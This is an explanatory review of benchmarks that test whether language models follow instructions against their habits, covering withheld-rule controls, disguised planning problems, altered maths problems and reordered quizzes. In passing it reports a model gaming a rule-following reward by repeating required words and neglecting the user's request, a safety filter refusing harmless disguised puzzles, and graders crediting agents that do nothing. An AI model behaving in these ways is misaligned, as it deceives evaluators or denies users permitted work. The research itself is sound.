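The calculation is easiest when the default rate is zero. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a project file to tell Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to start every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so the instruction must have produced the comments in the other runs. The agent still left some out, and each further function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by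 about 5.6% on average. This pattern varied by task, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. The length of the file, the position of the rule and a contradictory rule in a second file had no detectable effect.

Compliance with real project rules is harder to interpret because many rules describe common practice. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions from public projects with the code changes that agents made. Average compliance was 59.8%, with a sharp split between instructions that agents always followed and ones they never followed. The study had no comparison run without the instructions, so some of the rules that agents always followed may just describe what they do by default. An agent can also pick up a convention from the existing code without the rule.

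Two other studies removed the whole project file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that these files didn't significantly improve agents' performance. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness on three Python projects, but couldn't rule out one of up to 10 to 15 points. Correct code is a poor measure of obedience, though, because a file can change how an agent works without changing its success rate. In the second study, for example, one way of supplying the file reduced unnecessary test runs.

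Running a test without the rule can also distinguish between models that look equally obedient with it. *HireWatch* (2026) tested whether 18 models comply with American employment law when an organisation pressures them to break it. An instruction naming the relevant laws cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate from 36.9% to 1.2%. Several Claude models had violation rates near zero with or without the instruction. All these models look compliant when given the instruction, but only Gemini's result shows that the instruction had an effect.

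Sometimes the rule turns out to do almost nothing. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), models decided cases under written rules, and emotional personal stories hardly affected their decisions. Deleting the rules that made such stories inadmissible changed the results by only 0.9%. (A control like this needs to remove every instruction that covers the same point, since one remaining copy may be enough.)

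### Rules that oppose the default

Huang and colleagues used withheld rules on a larger scale in Harness-IF. Its main test has 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules placed across the system prompt, project files and other instruction surfaces. Twelve models did every task three times, and 256 different rules were judged kept or broken at least once.

To find the default behaviour, Huang and colleagues ran tasks on nine models without giving them the target rule. They labelled a rule "against-prior" if at least five models went against it. One such rule prohibited an extra documentation file. The task invited explanation, and two agents wrote the file despite the rule.

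Against-prior accuracy is the share of these rules that an agent keeps when it does receive them:

AP-Acc(a) = (1 / N_a) Σ z_{a,i,r}, summed over tasks i and against-prior rules r.

Here z is 1 if agent a kept rule r in task i and 0 if it broke the rule, and N_a is the number of such verdicts. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | All rules | Against-prior rules | Gap in points |
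|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |

All 12 models scored lower on against-prior rules than on all rules combined, by 3.6 to 7.4 points and by 5.8 on average. This understates the difference between the two kinds of rule, because against-prior rules account for 52% of the verdicts in the combined score. Comparing them with only the remaining rules would give an average gap of about 12 points (5.8 / 0.48).

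The published gap was larger, at 13.1 points, among rules that a program checked. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of rules that programs can check, but much of the increase is arithmetic. Only 19% of these verdicts concern against-prior rules, so the against-prior score overlaps less with the overall score. Comparing against-prior rules with only the remaining rules gives a gap of about 16 points, not much larger than the 12 points for the full set.

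Models kept only 54.5% of the rules in the user's message, compared with 73.6% of those in the system prompt. The labels help explain this gap, because every scored rule in the user's message was against-prior, while the other surfaces had a mix. The low score therefore doesn't show that models neglect users, and in the separate conflict experiment the user's instructions tied for first place.

### How far to trust the gap

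The main weakness is the judge, GPT-5.2, which helped decide about 87% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of the cases, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 that both could score. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.16. Switching judges lowered one model's pass rate by 40 points and raised two others' by 33.

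The absolute scores therefore mean little, and small differences between models mean even less. For example, GLM-5.1 overtakes Claude Haiku 4.5 on against-prior rules, but the test can't reliably separate any two neighbouring models. There is better evidence for the direction of the gap, which was positive for every model on the rules checked by a program rather than a judge.

Some of the labels are uncertain too. Only 44% of the against-prior verdicts use a label that came from the withheld-rule runs. Another 47% use labels the researchers had assigned earlier, and the origin of the rest is unknown. Some of the 12 tested models were also among the nine used to find the defaults, but their average gap (6.1 points) was nearly the same as that of the other tested models (5.6).

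Against-prior accuracy still doesn't measure how much an instruction changes behaviour, because up to four of the nine models may have kept an against-prior rule without being told to. Requiring seven of the nine to break it reduced the gap only slightly, from 11.8 to 10.2 points among rules with observed labels. A harder problem is that models may omit an action, such as an extra validation step, by default because it takes effort. A model could then score badly on a rule requiring that action because the work is difficult, not because it ignored the instruction. Publishing each model's success rate with and without the same rule would separate these explanations better than comparing different rules.

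### A separate default for each model

A rule against bullet points changes a model's behaviour only if the model would otherwise have used them. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes each model's answer to the same question, without formatting instructions, as that model's default. A rule counts as a correction if it forbids a feature of that answer or requires one the answer lacks.

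The benchmark has 5,000 instructions based on 910 questions, each with three formatting rules. The same correction appears in several versions of an instruction, with different rules around it. For groups of one, two and three corrections, the researchers calculate the share in which the model makes every correction in every version that requires it. The final score is the average of these three shares.

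Kimi K3 had the highest score of ten models, with an average of 64.7%, and the lowest score was 34.0%. Kimi K3 succeeded with 80.2% of single corrections, 63.9% of pairs and 50.0% of groups of three. A model that follows more instructions overall can be worse at changing its own defaults. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all three rules slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B (66.4% against 65.5%) but scored lower on corrections (44.8% against 47.8%).

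The correction scores can't be compared directly with the ordinary ones because they require success across several versions. The researchers also removed the easiest instructions, so the scores probably understate everyday performance. If a model uses a list only some of the time, its one unconstrained answer doesn't reliably show its default.

### Early tests that opposed habit

Earlier tests often assumed what the default was and asked for the opposite. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, did this in classification tasks by changing the verbalizer, which maps each category to the word the model must output. For a favourable film review, the natural label was "positive", a neutral one was "foo", and an unnatural one was "negative". The reviews and the skill needed to classify them stayed the same.

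GPT-4 did almost equally well with natural and neutral labels, but averaged 15.7 points lower with unnatural ones. In the hardest version, where the usual label names were swapped, it averaged close to the 50% expected from guessing. The swap lowered its score by only 5 points on film reviews but by 99 points on SICK, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, so it got at most 1% right on SICK.

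A model that guessed on SICK would have been right about half the time, so a score near zero means GPT-4 could tell the categories apart but nearly always gave the usual label. Asking it to reason step by step raised its average above chance, though the average remained 24.3 points below the score with natural labels. Researchers have since used the method elsewhere, including in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers models that also process images.

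*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In four of the 11 winning tasks, an instruction conflicted with a familiar word, phrase or pattern.

| Task | Example | Required | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains a typing error | prios | priors |
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with a given word | heavy | fonder |
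| Redefine | Treat π as 462 and give its first digit | 4 | 3 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Finish A, B, A, B, A unexpectedly | A | B |

On the first three tasks, the largest model in nearly every series did worse than the smallest. GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than any of the GPT-3 models. Training to follow instructions didn't reliably help either, and some models with that training showed a stronger downward trend on Resisting Correction. The researchers suggest that larger models learn common phrases more thoroughly, which makes the phrases harder to override.

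The trend did not always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the contest's 11 tasks recovered in sufficiently large models. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on all 11. That is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence of instruction following, because the model can copy the pattern in the example.

Newer small models show a clearer improvement with size. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, give the opposite sentiment of a text, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly under the normal instruction. If y is the correct answer, ŷ_s the model's answer under the normal instruction and ŷ_n its answer under the unusual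 one, the failure rate is

P(ŷ_n = y | ŷ_s = y).

On the three multiple-choice sets, the models were told to avoid the correct answer. The 0.8-billion-parameter model still gave it 71% to 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model gave it 0.5% to 4% of the time. Random guessing among four options would give the correct answer 25% of the time, so the larger model was clearly avoiding it. Size didn't always help, since the 27-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 9-billion one on MultiArith. The arithmetic measure is lenient, because it counts any number other than the original answer as a success, even if it isn't double the original.

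### Requests that training rarely contains

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to eight kinds of unusual request. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. They include requests for code without comments and for text with a set number of spelling mistakes. In one, the model gets ten easy questions and must answer exactly five correctly. The table shows English scores for the whole test and three of its categories.

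| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Question correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 83.7 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 67.2 | 80.1 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54.2 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.9 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34.4 | 72.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |

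The version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval but 15th on this benchmark, so a high score on ordinary checkable instructions does little to predict performance on unusual ones. But the benchmark's overall score combines several skills. In one question-correction example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total output over 20 days. A good reply points out that the correct answer, 1,520, isn't among the options, although the prompt never asks the model to check them. This tests whether a model notices a faulty question more than whether it follows an instruction.

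The test also doesn't include runs with the rule withheld. Its designers inferred the habits from their experience preparing training data, so a particular model's default may differ. Scores can also differ by language. Qwen3-235B with reasoning scored 70.6 on the Chinese questions, 16 points higher than on the English ones. The designers don't claim that the requests are useful in themselves, and they compare the benchmark to an IQ test.

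### When reasoning returns to a familiar problem

A habit can also affect how a model solves a problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changed one condition in well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model read "permanently" as "temporarily" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence anyway. The altered handbooks in HANDBOOK.md guard against remembered rules in a similar way.

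To exclude cases where a model overlooked the change, the researchers counted only runs whose first 15 paragraphs showed that the model had understood the conditions. A language model judged whether they did. The table gives the percentage of these runs with a correct answer, for models with and without long built-in reasoning. The researchers asked all the models to reason step by step.

| Model | Changed AIME, no built-in reasoning | Changed AIME, built-in reasoning | Puzzles, no built-in reasoning | Puzzles, built-in reasoning |
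|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1% | 33.3% | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2% | 24.1% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 50.5% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8% | 57.0% | 80.0% | 65.9% |

Built-in reasoning lowered both Qwen models' puzzle scores by about 36 points but barely changed Gemini's. The changed AIME set has only 34 problems, so the smaller gaps on it are uncertain.

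Jang and colleagues also measured how much of the reasoning followed the original solution. They turned each paragraph into a numerical representation of its meaning and compared it with written solutions to the original and changed problems. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the changed one. Accuracy held up until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In wrong answers, contamination grew as the reasoning continued.

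Cutting the reasoning short raised Qwen3-32B's score on the changed AIME problems from 33.3% to 53.7%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%. Adding a note that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow its instructions worked better, because the best of three such notes raised the score on the changed problems to 45.3% without lowering the score on the originals. The other two notes gave smaller gains.

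These results seem to conflict with *Inverse IFEval*, where reasoning generally improved scores. The difference may depend on where the unusual part appears. Most of *Inverse IFEval* openly asks for something odd, and reasoning lets the model plan how to do it. In the changed problems, the odd part is a condition inside a familiar question, and long reasoning gives the model more chances to explain it away. The *Inverse IFEval* scores on question correction, where the odd part is also inside the question, fit this explanation. On those tasks, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 29 points lower than the non-reasoning version in English and 28 points lower in Chinese, although it scored higher overall in both languages. The two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

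## Testing whether the skill survives new wording, names and rules

Jang and colleagues' changed puzzles kept a familiar story and altered the logic underneath. Researchers can also do the reverse. They keep the logic of a task and change its wording, names or layout, so that a remembered solution stops helping. If a model works only from the instructions, its chance of success on a task with logic L should be the same under a familiar surface s and a new surface s′:

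P(success | L, s) = P(success | L, s′).

A lower score under s′ suggests that the model relied on something in the old surface. But a new surface can also make a task longer, harder or less clear, and then the score would drop even for a model that remembered nothing. (Withholding a rule answers a different question, whether the rule has any effect at all.)

### One problem in two wordings

*PlanBench* (2022) tests planning with the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld. Its disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, gives the actions and facts unrelated names. The idea comes from a domain Drew McDermott made for planning research, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) shows one problem in both versions.

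| | Plain prompt | Disguised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange. Red, orange and yellow are on the table. Nothing is on red, blue or yellow. The hand is empty. | b craves c. Planet a, c, d. Province a, b, d. Harmony. |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | c craves b |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put blue down | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
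| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

Both prompts give the rules in full. In the disguised one, for example, an object can be "attacked" if it has "province" and "planet" and if "harmony" is true, and the attack gives it "pain". This corresponds to an empty hand picking up a clear block from the table and holding it. Anyone who applies the stated rules finds the same four moves in both versions.

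The table below shows how many of 600 small problems, with three to five blocks, each model solved without a worked example.

| Model | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

*PlanBench* attributed an earlier drop of this kind to pattern matching, on the grounds that real reasoning would have survived the change of names.

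### What else the disguise changes

The new names could mislead a model as well as keep it from recalling problems it has seen. Words such as "attack" and "pain" have their own meanings, and Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no answers because its safety filter flagged the disguised problems as possibly dangerous. Random strings remove those meanings, but GPT-4 did no better with them. In the original PlanBench tests, it solved 26 of 600 problems with the misleading words and 12 with random strings, so misleading words can't be the main cause of its failure.

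A model might also make mistakes when translating the strange terms back into blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by putting the translation in the prompt. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with 35% on the plain version. This is the best evidence in the study that GPT-4 depended on the familiar wording, although the translation also made the prompt longer.

Added difficulty is a serious alternative explanation for o1-preview's failures on renamed problems. It solved 224 of 600 problems when the researchers used random strings as names. Vague English wasn't the cause, because the problems were described in an unambiguous formal language. But o1-preview also solved only 24% of 110 larger problems with ordinary names. A model that close to its limit could fail under any extra load, including keeping track of strange names.

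Valmeekam and colleagues also ran a conventional planning program, which solved every problem in both versions. This confirms that the logic is unchanged, but not that the two versions are equally hard to read, because the program ignores what names mean. People would make a better comparison. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) includes them in the opposite kind of test, which pairs riddles that have a trick answer with altered versions where the trick no longer applies. A model that relies on recall should give the old trick answer to the altered version, whereas one that only finds it difficult should make a mixture of mistakes.

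### Disguised planning in later models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains and made disguised versions by replacing every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

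| Model | Plain, of 360 | Disguised, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The best conventional planner solved 234 tasks in each set. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it on the tasks with meaningless names, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can plan only by retrieving familiar plans.

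However, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the underlying game from its structure despite the disguise. This happened in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. Gemini had a net loss of seven solved tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had been raising Gemini's score, the loss should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

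Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of its small loss. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost more, so they may depend more on names. They could do so without recalling solutions, because it is sensible when planning to infer from a name like "drive" that a truck will change places.

Newer models still differ widely on Mystery Blocksworld. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5.4. The changed names may not explain GPT-5.4's low score, since it also solved only 21.3% of the problems in Depots, which uses ordinary names. A model graded each plan by comparing it with a reference plan, so it could also have rejected valid alternatives.

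When GPT-5.4 instead translated the disguised problems into a formal planning language, with several rounds of repair, and left the search for a solution to planning software, the success rate was 100%. So the model could read the unfamiliar rules accurately but had trouble finding a plan that satisfied them. A test that scores only the finished plan doesn't separate these two skills.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

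In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 problems with the same reasoning steps as the originals. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. The researchers suggest that some of the original problems may have leaked into the training data.

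They also stress how much a model's score varied from set to set. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and for Phi-3.5-mini about 15. This is weak evidence of fragile reasoning. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance on every problem. Its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points,

and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The expected gap is smaller if some problems are always easy for the model, but chance could still account for much of what Mirzadeh and colleagues saw.

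The drop from the original problems is harder to attribute to chance, because so many models showed it. But the 21 results aren't independent, since every model answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, all the models would score higher on them.

Changing names and numbers separately is useful because a new name adds no arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores fell less when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. They kept the new numbers in a similar range and checked that the models could still do the arithmetic. The result fits partial memory of the original problems better than memory of their exact wording, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

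The largest losses, up to 65%, came from adding a statement that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. This changes more than the wording or names, because school problems rarely include useless facts, so a reader may reasonably assume that the added fact matters and try to use it. Telling the model that some information may be irrelevant would help distinguish that misreading from a failure to reason.

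### The dispute over chain of thought as a mirage

Outsiders don't know exactly what text a commercial model was trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A two-step problem applies one operation after another, and the intermediate string serves as the chain of thought.

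The models were right 100% of the time on combinations of operations they had seen in training, but 0.01% of the time on a new combination of familiar operations. When the new problem was to move the first letter twice, they always wrote the intermediate string correctly but nearly always gave the wrong answer.

The two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer, but their intermediate step was always wrong because they reproduced the step from the order they had practised. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning in general works near the training data and breaks down away from it.

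The experiment proves that a model *can* write reasoning that is only imitation. It is weaker evidence about models trained on a large part of the internet, because ordinary text contains a huge variety of combinations, while training on three fixed combinations gives a model little from which to learn that operations combine freely. The small models quickly learned unseen combinations when these were added as just 0.015% of the training data, so the missing skill was not hard to learn.

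Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary models, LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, and found similar trends. But narrow fine-tuning can itself teach a model to repeat one procedure, much as the example runs in ReAct prompts did.

Their theory adds little support. It says that, apart from a small sampling term,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test data differ from the training data. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, and the limit is at least 2B. No error can exceed B, so the formula allows any result, including a perfect score.

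### Rules that models have not practised

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had over-learned IFEval's rules, so they built IFBench (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). It attaches new types of rule to 300 real user requests. One rule requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. *STAIF* (2026) gives strict pass rates for the same models on IFEval and IFBench.

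| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.8% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.4% | 39.7% |

Pyatkin and colleagues treat the gap as a failure to generalise, but they also chose the new rules to be challenging. Writing three sentences with the same number of characters and no shared words would be hard even with practice. A fair test of generalisation would use new rules that are no harder than the old ones.

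One of their training experiments comes close. Using rules that contain a number, such as a maximum number of sentences, they trained one model on limits of 20 to 40 and another on the limits of 1 to 20 used in the test. The first model scored consistently lower. Both models took the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Both had also trained on the same rules, so the first model's skill didn't carry over fully to new values. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

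*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2026) tested 46 models on *IFEval++*, a modified IFEval. Subtle changes to the prompt lowered scores here too, by 61.8% in the worst case.

### What training on varied rules recovers

Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 29 more types of rule for training, combined them with IFEval's, and trained models on them using reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Training on several rules per prompt worked better than on one. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. For the last column, the reward also depended on a second model's rating of the whole answer. AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality.

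| Test | Before | Rules rewarded | Rules and quality rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Rewarding the model only for following the rules raised its IFBench score by 19 points but lowered its answer quality score by 12. In one case, when a user asked how a flower shop should set its prices and required certain words in the answer, the model repeated those words in bold, over and over. With the quality reward, the answers recovered, but most of the IFBench gain disappeared. Some of the 19-point gain therefore seems to have come from neglecting the user's request.

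The training and test rules are also less separate than they sound. Both lists include a rule to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, and both require palindromes, one in training and ten in the test. Part of the improvement therefore comes from practice on rules similar to the test rules. *VerIF* (2025) provides broader evidence of transfer, since training on five types of rule improved results on most of IFEval's types, including some outside the five.

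Scores have since risen a great deal. In May 2026, Ai2 listed IFBench scores of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. These models clearly follow such rules better than those of 2025, but the rules may not have been new to them, because IFBench's rules, checkers and training set had been public for months by then.

### The same questions in a different order

An agent often has to follow steps out of their written order, for example when a procedure sends it from step 4 to step 9. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) tests this with prompts containing 10 to 300 quiz questions. An arrow after each question points to the number of the question the model should answer next. In the "linear" version, this is always the following question. In the "jumping" version, the model moves ahead by a fixed distance and wraps around at the end, so five questions with a jump of two give the order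 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The jump and the number of questions must have no common factor greater than 1, or the path would return to the start before reaching every question.

| Model | Each question alone | List in order | List with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |

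The headline drop of up to 72 points is the difference between the first column and the last. Qwen3-30B without reasoning had already lost about 35 of those points when the questions came as an ordinary list. Comparing the second and third columns measures the effect of order better, because both have the same questions and the same length.

The scoring magnifies that effect. A judge compares the answers with the correct list position by position. If a model skips the tenth of 100 questions and answers all the others correctly, it gets credit for only nine. Between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, were correct answers to some other question in the prompt. A model that loses its place has failed to follow the order, but one skipped question shouldn't make 90 correct answers count as wrong. Scoring each jump by whether the model went where the last arrow pointed would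 fix this.

Stopping early is a separate problem. A follow-up thesis, *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026), used more structured prompts, some of which had the model write out its path first. The share of questions the models attempted rose from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%. The models still struggled mostly with keeping to the path. A harness could remove much of that difficulty by showing the agent one question at a time and storing the next number in code.

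*CDR-Bench* (2026) tests models on data-cleaning tasks where the order of operations changes the result. Counting only problems that a model solved in every order tested, models solved fewer than 5% of one kind and fewer than 19% of another. Like pass^k, this measure requires repeated success, so an unreliable model would score low even if order made no difference.

### Leaked tasks and credit for doing nothing

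New wording, names and rules help only while they are new to the model. Public test questions can end up in training data, and so can the types of rule behind them, as happened with IFEval's rule types in *Tulu 3*. Pyatkin and colleagues took their user requests from unreleased chat logs, which protected the first round of results. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks, but Gemini still recognised half of the domains. The most durable protection is to generate new versions for every evaluation and keep them private until it ends.

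A test can also give credit without measuring any skill. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025), a set of guidelines for building and auditing tests of agents, found that an agent that does nothing could earn credit. This can happen when a grader checks only the final state of a database. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that never reads the request is marked correct.

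An agent that does nothing would score the same on the plain and disguised versions of the test, so it would look perfectly robust. Running a do-nothing agent first shows how much of the score an agent can get without acting. Pairing each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one is better still, because no fixed response can pass both.

### What proofs of open problems add

In 2026, AI systems found proofs for open mathematical problems. A model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written, so these results are strong evidence against the view that models only reproduce solutions from their training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and a proof of an open problem meets that definition. Even if the models' proofs recombine familiar techniques, much of human mathematics does too.

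The proofs don't measure how well a model follows instructions, because any valid proof counts as a success. If a mathematician asked for a proof that avoids a certain lemma, uses a given notation and fits on ten pages, a model could ignore all three requests and still produce a proof that a checker would accept. Measuring instruction following also requires knowing how often an agent complies, and a published proof may be the one success among many attempts. Researchers could instead ask for proofs of the same theorems with and without an arbitrary restriction, such as a ban on proof by contradiction, and count how often the restriction changes the proof.
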